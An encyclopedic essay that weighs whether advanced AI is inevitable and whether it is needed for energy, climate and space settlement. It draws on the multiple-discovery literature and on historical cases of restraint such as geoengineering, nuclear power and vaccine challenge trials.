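# Is the development of artificial intelligence inevitable, and is it necessary for energy, climate and space settlement?

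## What the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, and to the field that builds them. Two claims about its future are often made together. The first is that competition and profit make far more powerful AI unavoidable. The second is that humanity needs such AI to solve its energy and climate problems and to settle space. People who accept both claims tend to conclude that slowing AI development would be futile, and a mistake even if it worked. That conclusion requires fairly strong versions of both claims, but people often defend weaker ones.

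AI is already very capable. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling about every four months. These models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

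Nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. "Advanced AI" here covers both, and the "development" in dispute is the step from today's models to advanced AI.

Definitions of AGI vary so much that the choice of definition can settle whether it is inevitable. OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes AGI as technology that could match human intelligence at many tasks without specific training for them. Today's models arguably meet that definition, in which case AGI already exists and it is too late to prevent it. In a New York Times profile reprinted by the NZ Herald (2023), the reporter Cade Metz describes AGI as a machine that could do anything the human brain could do, which no existing system can.

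### Four senses of "inevitable"

Metz's profile is also the source of a much-repeated wording of the first claim. Its subject is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. "Technology happens because it is possible," Altman told Metz over dinner in 2019. He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Manhattan Project and who, in Metz's account, believed that scientific progress made the atomic bomb inevitable. Taken literally the sentence is too strong, since plenty of possible things never happen because nobody pays for them. A defender presumably means one of the following:

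- Someone will build advanced AI eventually.
- Someone will build it soon.
- No single actor, whether a company or a state, can stop it.
- No coalition of actors can stop it.

Altman has been more confident that superintelligence will arrive eventually than that it will arrive soon. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that it was possible within "a few thousand days", then added, in the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". Three thousand days from that essay runs to the end of 2032. Predicting that something will happen "eventually" is safe because no passing year can refute it, but for the same reason the prediction is of little use to anyone making a decision. It fits arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2300 equally well, and even a fifty-year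 delay would matter a good deal to the people who lived through it.

Some forecasters give dates for "soon". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. But the 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same people call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. So some of the shortest forecasts are predictions of what will happen if nobody intervenes, made by people who do not think the outcome is inevitable.

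The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in his newsletter Obsolete that the usual argument inside AI companies is that if we don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. This may well be true for any single company. Suppose five companies are each about two years from AGI. If one closes its project, its customers and many of its engineers move to the other four, and the date hardly shifts. Now suppose all five companies and their host governments agree to stop and to let inspectors into one another's data centers, and nobody else has the hardware. Then the work stops for as long as the agreement lasts. A coalition could therefore stop AGI even if none of its members could do so alone.

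If no coalition can stop advanced AI, then no single company or state can either. That makes "no coalition can stop it" the strongest claim, and a lot depends on who is in the coalition. Quartz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in January 2026 of a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". According to i-SCOOP's summary, he also argues that stopping development in democracies simply hands the advantage to their adversaries. If he is right, a coalition of democracies would fail, but it doesn't follow that a coalition including their adversaries would. Eisikovits (2024) makes a similar point about military AI in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* He grants that the argument from what China and Russia are doing is compelling, but objects that it distracts from the possibility of agreeing on limits with them.

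Technological determinism is a more sweeping view, in which coalitions hardly matter. It holds that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter, and the startup Mechanize has defended a version of it in an essay. Followers of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favor of the fastest possible progress, even argue that AGI follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely quotes their manifesto on the "engine" of technology and capital: "This engine cannot be stopped." He replies that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. That is right, but it does not settle much, because deliberate choices can still have predictable results, such as a traffic jam every Friday. Whether AI is inevitable depends on whether the pressures on the people choosing leave them room to choose differently, which has to be shown with evidence.

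Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones and social media, which seemed a fixed fact of life for about fifteen years, until data on harm to teenagers' mental health came in and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. This is good evidence against the idea that people must use whatever exists, but weaker evidence against the idea that someone will build whatever is possible, because the schools removed phones from the classroom and did not undo their invention.

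The claim that nobody can stop the effort to build AGI is separate from the claim that the effort will succeed. No government ever stopped people from designing perpetual-motion machines, but nobody has built one that works. Given the pace of the last two years, few people would now expect AGI to fail in the same way.

### Necessary, helpful, sufficient

A technology is necessary for a goal if people cannot reach the goal without it. It is helpful if they reach the goal sooner or more cheaply with it, and sufficient if they need nothing else to reach it. An aircraft is helpful for crossing the Atlantic, since ships also get there, but it is necessary for crossing in under a day. So a claim of necessity nearly always depends on an unstated deadline or budget, and a tighter deadline can make a false claim true.

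The claim that AI is necessary is also a claim about a world without it. Nobody can observe that world, so success stories prove less than they seem to. If engineers used AI to design a better battery, AI helped. Whether they needed it depends on an estimate of what they would have done without it, and how much later.

Altman predicted in "The Intelligence Age" that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and "establishing a space colony" would "eventually become commonplace" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He named two ingredients, "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", and comes close to claiming that together they are sufficient. How far more intelligence would speed up work that involves building and testing things is a separate question. Altman does not say that people could not achieve these things without AI. Because he lists energy as an ingredient, the passage also does not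 support the idea that AI will solve the energy problem.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came nearer to necessity. He was speaking on October 1, 2024, at an energy summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank which, according to Disconnect, he funds himself. Schmidt had just listed some ways to save power, among them better batteries and lower losses in power lines, and had said that AI's needs would swamp them all. The host asked whether the country could meet those needs without missing its climate goals altogether. The reply, which ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* gives in context, was that the climate goals were out of reach anyway, because "we're not organized to do it". He went on: "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

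1. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not it constrains AI.
2. If it does not constrain AI, there is some chance that AI solves the problem.
3. Therefore it is better not to constrain AI.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and Schmidt supports it with an odd reason, a lack of organization. If people already know what to do and fail to organize themselves to do it, it is not obvious why more intelligence would help. A defender could answer that sufficiently cheap clean energy needs less organizing, because people will buy it for their own benefit. That is a fair answer, but it turns the argument into a prediction about how AI will affect the cost of energy, and Schmidt's remark contains no evidence on that.

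The word "anyway" raises a second problem. Even if we expect to miss the climate target, further emissions still do harm, because missing it narrowly is better than missing it by a lot. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's own emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mostly because of its data centers. The bet might still be a good one, but these emissions count against it, and the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*) is right to ask whether the benefits justify them.

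Some advocates are more careful. Brandt and Lesser (2023), Google's chief sustainability officer and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group, wrote that enabling AI through policy "may prove one of the most impactful climate actions" available. They claim only that AI may help, which could be true even if the world would have met its climate goals without it.

### Narrow AI and advanced AI

Schmidt presents a choice between betting on AI and constraining it, without distinguishing between at least two kinds of AI. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as forecasting weather or steering a rover. Advanced AI would do nearly everything. Today's general models, such as Claude, fall between the two. People frequently use evidence about narrow AI in arguments about advanced AI, where it often proves little.

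*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, contains both of the large claims. Schmidt told the committee that AI "offers the keys" to a modern energy system and is "central to future space dominance". His examples for energy are running the grid efficiently, predicting equipment failures and resisting cyberattacks. For space, they are autonomous systems, satellite constellations, space traffic and the analysis of images of the Earth. Narrow systems can do most of this work. SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI and Energy* (2024) likewise relies on smart grids and predictive maintenance for its "virtuous cycle", in which AI improves the energy system that then powers more AI. Schmidt's testimony also announces "the dawn of artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but its grid examples are, if anything, a mild reason to think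 the grid can do without AGI, though a reader could easily mistake them for a reason to build it.

The exception in the testimony is new energy technology, where Schmidt expects AI to speed up development and makes a case for fusion. Advanced AI might help substantially there. But he also says that mathematics and programming suit rapid self-improvement because a system can check its own results, "unlike biology and other fields that require real-world experimentation". The Riemann proof, nineteen months later, supports his point about mathematics, but fusion reactors and spacecraft do require real-world experimentation.

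Critics also treat results from narrow AI as evidence about AGI. Eisikovits cites AI systems' failure to predict which COVID-19 cases would become severe as a reason to doubt AI's promise in medicine. Those systems were narrow, and their failure provides about as little evidence about AGI as a grid controller's success does.

A limit on advanced AI need not restrict narrow AI, so the benefits of weather models and grid software would not necessarily be lost. But general models are taking over work that once needed special-purpose systems, and the same chips can run both, so a badly drafted rule could restrict tools it was not meant to cover.

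### How the claims support each other

In debate, a defender of both claims can use each one to avoid objections to the other. If a critic says that governments could stop advanced AI if they wanted to, the defender can answer that they should not want to, given the state of the climate. If the critic then doubts that AI is needed to address climate change, the defender can answer that this doesn't matter because AI is coming anyway. Both answers change the subject, and a listener who loses track may think that both objections have been answered when neither has.

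Neither claim implies the other. Spam is nearly inevitable on the internet, but nobody needs it. Hospitals do need new antibiotics, yet companies develop few because the drugs earn little. The two claims are also in some tension, because nobody has to be persuaded to build what will arrive regardless. Schmidt avoids this tension in his testimony by focusing on who will own AI. "We are in a race, and we must win," he told the committee, before asking for federal investment in the grid, in fusion and in space. His position is coherent, but the climate is a poor reason for wanting to win, because a stable climate would benefit every country no matter whose AI helped to bring it about.

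The two claims are connected because believing either one can make advanced AI more likely to be built. If enough people think they need it, they will pay for it, which makes someone more likely to build it even if they don't need it. If enough people think it is inevitable, they won't bother with an agreement to limit it that works only when others join. Unlike an eclipse, the arrival of advanced AI depends in part on what people expect of one another.

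This gives some force to a suspicion raised by Eisikovits, who points out that companies and entrepreneurs working on AI have an obvious interest in its seeming "inevitable and necessary", since they make their living from its adoption. Marcus says much the same of Schmidt, who has a large stake in companies that build AI. A motive does not refute a claim, however, and the motive is not always simple. Altman told Metz in 2023 that he held no stake in OpenAI, and according to Lovely, he and the heads of the other leading laboratories think there is a real possibility that AI will cause human extinction, which people do not usually say of a product they are trying to sell. But a motive does make the speaker's word weaker evidence. If someone would call a technology inevitable whether or not it was, their saying so should not change anyone's opinion, and the case has to rest on something a listener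 can check.

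## Does invention follow a fixed order?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that the history of invention shows people barely alter the course of technology. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and they expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone now decides. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor.

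The claim that invention follows a fixed order is about both which technologies arrive and in what order. There is much better evidence that the same technologies tend to appear than that they appear in a fixed order.

### From prerequisites to GPT-4

Some inventions have to come before others. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before someone could generate it. Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree of such dependencies, which people discover rather than design. This is true as far as it goes, but a tree of dependencies allows many different orders. If two lines of research each have five steps, and each step needs only the previous one in its line, the ten steps can come in 252 different orders. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, gives the example of computer security, where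 nothing forces people to develop tools for attack before tools for defense.

Prerequisites fix the course of invention only if people make each invention soon after it becomes possible. As evidence that they do, Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones.

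Their one estimate for AI, inferred from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, is that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap is short, but OpenAI was already trying to build the largest models it could. The estimate therefore measures how quickly a determined company used the hardware, not how long the hardware might have gone unused for this purpose if nobody had been so determined.

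### Multiple discovery

Barnett and colleagues draw on an old literature about multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Their examples include the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

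The sociologist Robert Merton drew a general thesis from such lists. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The Mechanize essay discusses the tools at length but says little about investigators' attention. The reply would presumably be that profit attracts it. That may well be right for AI, but then the essay's conclusion depends on incentives as well as on the tree, and governments often change incentives, for instance with taxes and subsidies.

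Merton also held that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He regarded even these as potential multiples, since other people may have been close behind and dropped the work when they heard the news. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis very hard to refute, because a discovery with two discoverers supports it and a discovery with one can be counted as a multiple that was cut short. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", so he seems to have noticed the problem.

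There is independent evidence that people often reach a result soon after someone else. The technology writer Kevin Kelly collects some of it in *Progression of the Inevitable*. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46% believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% said three times or more. In 45% of the cases in a study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions, both sides could prove that they had working models within six months of each other. Close timing is to be expected in such disputes, though.

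Kelly thinks three kinds of evidence point to inevitability. Measurable trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, stay on course despite attempts to change them. Isolated continents developed technologies in much the same order. Most inventions had more than one independent inventor. The evidence from Moore's law is weaker than it looks, because chipmakers used the law as a planning target and spent heavily to meet it.

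Kelly's conclusion is milder than that of Barnett and colleagues. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, since Edison had 23 predecessors, but that Edison's version, with its filament of carbonized bamboo, was not. His best example comes from the Second World War, when six teams in four countries, working in secrecy, each derived the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Four teams treated it as mere theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two made the bomb. The formula may have been bound to appear around then, but a great deal depended on which team put it to use, and the physics did not determine that.

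### What forty million papers show

Merton picked out 264 cases by hand. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested his thesis on more than 40 million journal articles from 1900 to 2020.

In Merton's model, many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, so the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare and unconnected events. If the average number of discoverers is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries have one discoverer, 18% have two, 6% have three, and fewer than one in 200 have five or more.

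The remaining 37% are never made. So even under the model its defenders used, multiple discovery doesn't imply that every possible discovery gets made. A higher average would reduce the share missed (to 5% with an average of three), but nobody can calculate the true average directly from a list that omits the missed discoveries.

To find multiples automatically, Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. Call the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself *A*, the number that cite both it and its references *B*, and the number that cite only its references *C*. The index is

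*D* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the new paper and have stopped citing its sources. Li and colleagues show that the score depends mostly on the paper's single most-cited reference, which the paper displaces much as light bulbs displaced candles. If several papers displace the same reference, they count as functionally equivalent, meaning that they solved the same problem. In 1936 and 1937, for instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Church with a formal calculus of functions and Turing with an imaginary machine.

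As a check, Li and colleagues found that highly disruptive papers share a field with the reference they displace 62% of the time, against 1.5% expected by chance. But some field labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", so a match is good evidence that two papers cover the same subject and much weaker evidence that they report the same discovery.

They then took 12,564 disruptive papers with at least 100 citations each and grouped those that displaced the same reference. The group sizes had a long tail, with far more large groups than in the Poisson distribution that independent chances would produce. The same pattern appeared in Merton's cases, in a larger historical list compiled by the psychologist Dean Simonton, and in a database of protein structures. Kelly had cited Simonton's fit to a Poisson curve as evidence for inevitability, so this result removes one piece of his evidence.

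Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another. That is probably true, though a long tail in the group sizes doesn't prove it. If a thousand researchers work on some problems and three work on others, group sizes will vary more than a single Poisson distribution predicts, even if everyone works alone. Their method also groups papers by a shared ancestor, so it could not have found discoverers who had nothing in common. The individual cases are better evidence against independence. For example, Li and colleagues list Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model.

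The index also makes errors in the other direction. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that it can hide genuine twins that cite each other. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. Later papers cited both, so the index treated each team's paper as building on its references, and one paper's score fell from 0.80 to −0.64. Kim and colleagues instead searched for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers used in the most similar way, and checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand. They judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which left 34 with an independent twin.

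Li and colleagues nevertheless hold that breakthroughs are inevitable "under the right intellectual conditions", with funding and institutions affecting how and when they happen. Ulkar Aghayeva doubts that multiple discoveries show even this much. In *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), an essay for the newsletter Measure for Measure, Aghayeva points out that researchers in one field have read the same papers and learned the same methods. We should expect them to reach the same results whether or not other routes were open, so their agreement is not evidence for either inevitability or contingency. I think this is right about the sciences, where researchers usually share the same training. It applies less to the telephone or the light bulb, whose inventors were a more varied group, although they too had read about the same electrical experiments.

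### Societies that had no contact

Isolated societies are a better test in principle, because their inventors worked independently. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues write that both had nonetheless developed irrigated farming, street grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

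Kelly compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia combined. The archeologist John Troeng had catalogued these inventions as arising independently in each region. The correlation between the sequences was 0.93, or 0.85 when Kelly added the Americas. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

These figures are high, but the catalog contains only inventions that all three regions made, so an invention unique to one region could not lower the correlation. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas. Some of the agreement comes from undisputed prerequisites, such as blades before axes. The most interesting part of Kelly's evidence is the regularities with no obvious cause, such as rock art always coming before sewing, though he acknowledges that his dates are loose.

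The wheel is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues, who list it among the things that separated civilizations developed independently. In Mesoamerica, archeologists have found wheels only on toys. Historians often explain this by the lack of draft animals. Drago is unconvinced, since people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Whatever the reason, Mesoamericans knew of the wheel and did without carts, so an invention can exist and have little effect. Kelly himself writes on his website, The Technium, that almost anything that can be built will sooner or later exist as a prototype, but few inventions will be widely adopted.

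The timescale also matters. People probably invented agriculture independently about six times, making it one of the best examples of convergence. But they began farming in the Middle East several thousand years earlier than in eastern North America. If AGI were inevitable only in the way that agriculture was, its timing could vary by thousands of years, and the people deciding about it today could ignore its inevitability.

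### How much early choices matter

Economists discuss this question as path dependence, the degree to which early events and choices change where a technology ends up. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy asks what would happen if we reran the history of technology. He adapts a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected that life would turn out radically different if its history were rewound and run again.

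His case for strong path dependence starts with the number of possible technologies. New technologies are largely combinations of existing ones, and 100 components can be combined three at a time in 161,700 ways and ten at a time in about 17 trillion ways. Nobody can try them all, and people explore them rather haphazardly. An option that gets an early lead, often by luck, then attracts more money, users and engineers, which extends the lead.

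Clancy counters that the useful combinations may be few even if the possible ones are many. Nature's regularities are the same for everyone, and there are probably many routes to discovering them. Unlike evolution, human inventors can also look ahead. He concludes that people can strongly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will probably emerge eventually. I think this is the most reasonable reading of the evidence. It also leaves Barnett and colleagues' argument without most of the support it needs, because people who want to slow AI hope to change its timing and sequence.

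Movable type illustrates both halves of Clancy's view. Printers in China had it centuries before Gutenberg, so the idea came up more than once. But Chinese printers needed thousands of characters while European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and the same basic invention had much larger consequences in Europe.

Drago's main example of deliberate steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while fossil fuels were still cheaper, until the new sources could compete. The subsidies made solar power cheap sooner, which makes a large difference for climate change, even if determinists are right that it would have become cheap eventually.

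AI's own history contains choices of this sort. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading models, rather than keep it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with pledges from donors who, Drago says, expected no return. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that its early backers included people who had made their money in the dot-com era. This doesn't prove that AI would have stalled otherwise, but Drago thinks these decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. If that is even roughly correct, the timing was not fixed in advance.

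Later accounts tend to leave such decisions out. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how Altman, in "The Intelligence Age", reduces years of investment and rival research programs to the statement that deep learning worked. The statement is accurate, but it makes a successful bet sound like the discovery of an existing fact.

### Inventions that nobody made

Museums and patent offices hold the inventions people made. A historian who works backward from them will find that each invention had its prerequisites in place and, quite often, several inventors working on it. But the historian won't find a device that was possible in 1850 and that nobody has thought of since. This selection bias can make invention seem more inevitable than it was.

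When an invention or discovery is lost or ignored and later reappears, we can see a delay that would otherwise be hidden. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for predicting the positions of heavenly bodies in the second century BC, and according to Drago, nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, but biologists ignored them for about 35 years, until three biologists independently rediscovered them around 1900. If Mendel had not published, we would take those three discoveries as evidence that genetics arrived on time.

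Drago complains that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. If a possible technology fails to appear, defenders of the thesis can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage or that we have not waited long enough. This is a fair complaint about the general thesis, but a version with a time limit could be tested. For example, if Barnett and colleagues said that no technology with a large economic advantage will lag its prerequisites by more than ten years, one clear counterexample would refute them.

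*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes further and argues that the dispute is largely philosophical. It argues that anyone who predicts that AI will transform society has to take a position on three questions that evidence cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how much history to extrapolate from, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. It also gives examples of confident curve-fitting that went badly wrong. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponentials, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

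The argument about intelligence is overstated. Whether a machine truly understands mathematics may be a philosophical question, but whether it can help prove the Riemann hypothesis was an empirical one, which Alpöge's proof with Claude answered in November 2026. The argument about history is stronger. Agriculture and writing appear repeatedly over ten thousand years, while a twenty-year view shows a few companies making decisions that could have gone otherwise. Both patterns are real, and the shorter-term one is more relevant to the next decade.

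### One refusal and many

The lists of multiples do support the conclusion that one inventor's refusal usually delays an invention only briefly, if at all. If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, Héroult would still have found the same process for making aluminum in 1886. The biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Kelly cites, thinks even relativity would have come without Einstein, though "not for at least ten years or more". That would be a long delay in AI, where the transformer is less than ten years old.

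Multiple discoveries show what happens when several people are trying to do the same thing and one of them gets there first, so they don't establish that a joint refusal would change little. Nobody proposed that everyone able to make aluminum by Hall and Héroult's method agree not to, so their case doesn't show what such an agreement would have done.

Leading AI models also cost more to develop than Hall's invention did. Hall could assemble his equipment himself, whereas training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips. The GPT-4 estimate also assumes this need for computing power, which it treats as the last prerequisite to arrive. The expense limits how many parties could build such a model, so fewer would have to join in refusing to build one, at least until costs fall and more can afford it. Barnett and colleagues believe that such refusals fail whenever a technology offers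 quick and overwhelming advantages. Testing this claim about restraint means looking at technologies that people had reason to want but tried to hold back.

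## Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, collects cases of people holding back technologies in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held off because of harms that would fall on others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. This restriction matters because Barnett and colleagues can readily accept that people give up technologies they never much wanted.

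Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

### A taboo among climate scientists

No country has tried the best-studied form of geoengineering, which would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the Earth by about 0.5°C for a few years. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

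Heninger argues that scientists stopped the work at its earliest stage. Until 2006, a taboo limited journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Experiments remained difficult because most climate scientists opposed the idea, government funders tended to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual tests. *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (Harvard Magazine, 2024) reported that Harvard had suspended its own project. Nobody has measured the risks, partly because opponents blocked the experiments, so governments won't act.

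The temptation may also have been smaller than the trillions suggest. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year. But *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the direct cost of a large program in the tens of billions, so a country paying for everyone might gain nothing. The program would also need a hundred or more specialized aircraft. Horton and colleagues think that ten states could manage this, and that only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. Those few governments therefore held back from an expensive program that would mostly have benefited other countries.

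The taboo is now weakening. Make Sunsets, a Californian startup, has released 213 balloons of sulfur dioxide and sells the supposed effect as "cooling credits", according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). The quantities are too small to affect the climate, but Mexico banned the practice anyway. Stardust, a better-funded startup, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) surveys the bills that many US state legislatures have introduced to prohibit or restrict such work. Disapproval from other scientists worked well as a restraint while only scientists were interested, but investors have less reason to care about it.

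### Protest, accidents and lost practice

In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a nuclear plant planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Campaigns like this grew into national organizations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to Heninger's study of nuclear power. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States started building a reactor that was later finished. Heninger isn't sure whether activists planned this outcome or the regulator had no reason to want new plants.

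In parts of Europe, voters and politicians openly decided to give up nuclear power after accidents. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to leave nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation there. Closing half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year, including damage to the climate, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits of less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion. France, which had the same reactors available and knew about the same accidents, gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

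Heninger imagines the United States moving 20% of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear plants built under better rules. Saving $20 per megawatt-hour would come to $16 billion a year, and the cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. Coal is the favorable comparison, and this scenario replaces all of it, since coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity in 2022. Replacing natural gas instead would bring a direct saving close to zero and prevent about 2,000 deaths.

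The restraint on nuclear power also reinforced itself. Most technologies get cheaper with practice, and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by roughly the same fraction. If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings bring the cost down to about a tenth. Nuclear power followed a curve of this kind until around 1970, as Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay on the lessons of Heninger's cases. Then utilities mostly stopped ordering reactors, so builders stopped learning and costs stayed high, which gave utilities another reason not to order. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so physics alone can't explain the American price.

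AI is now one of the reasons this restraint may end. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes much of the new enthusiasm for nuclear power to planned data centers, and Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* lists even Italy among the countries with plans to expand. Local opposition could still hinder expansion, particularly if communities near new plants bear the risks but receive little of the money, a problem that Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes.

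### Blame for harm but not for delay

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect far fewer volunteers and can get an answer in two months. About 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

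Heninger's study of challenge trials estimates that running them sooner would have brought the vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic's economic damage and deaths were spread evenly over time, that would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. The estimate is generous because it assumes that researchers finished preparing by July 2020, about six months after scientists identified the virus, while Heninger gives eight months as the fastest possible preparation. A second method, which compares death rates before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 lives saved. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* discusses another estimate, which puts the time saved at one to eight months.

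Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve medical research, could refuse challenge trials. Congress established these boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Board members can expect public blame if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but hardly any if they refuse a trial and a vaccine comes two months late, even though far more people may die from the delay. They also don't share in the profits or prestige when a trial succeeds. Even so, the boards have slowed challenge trials without stopping them. About 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

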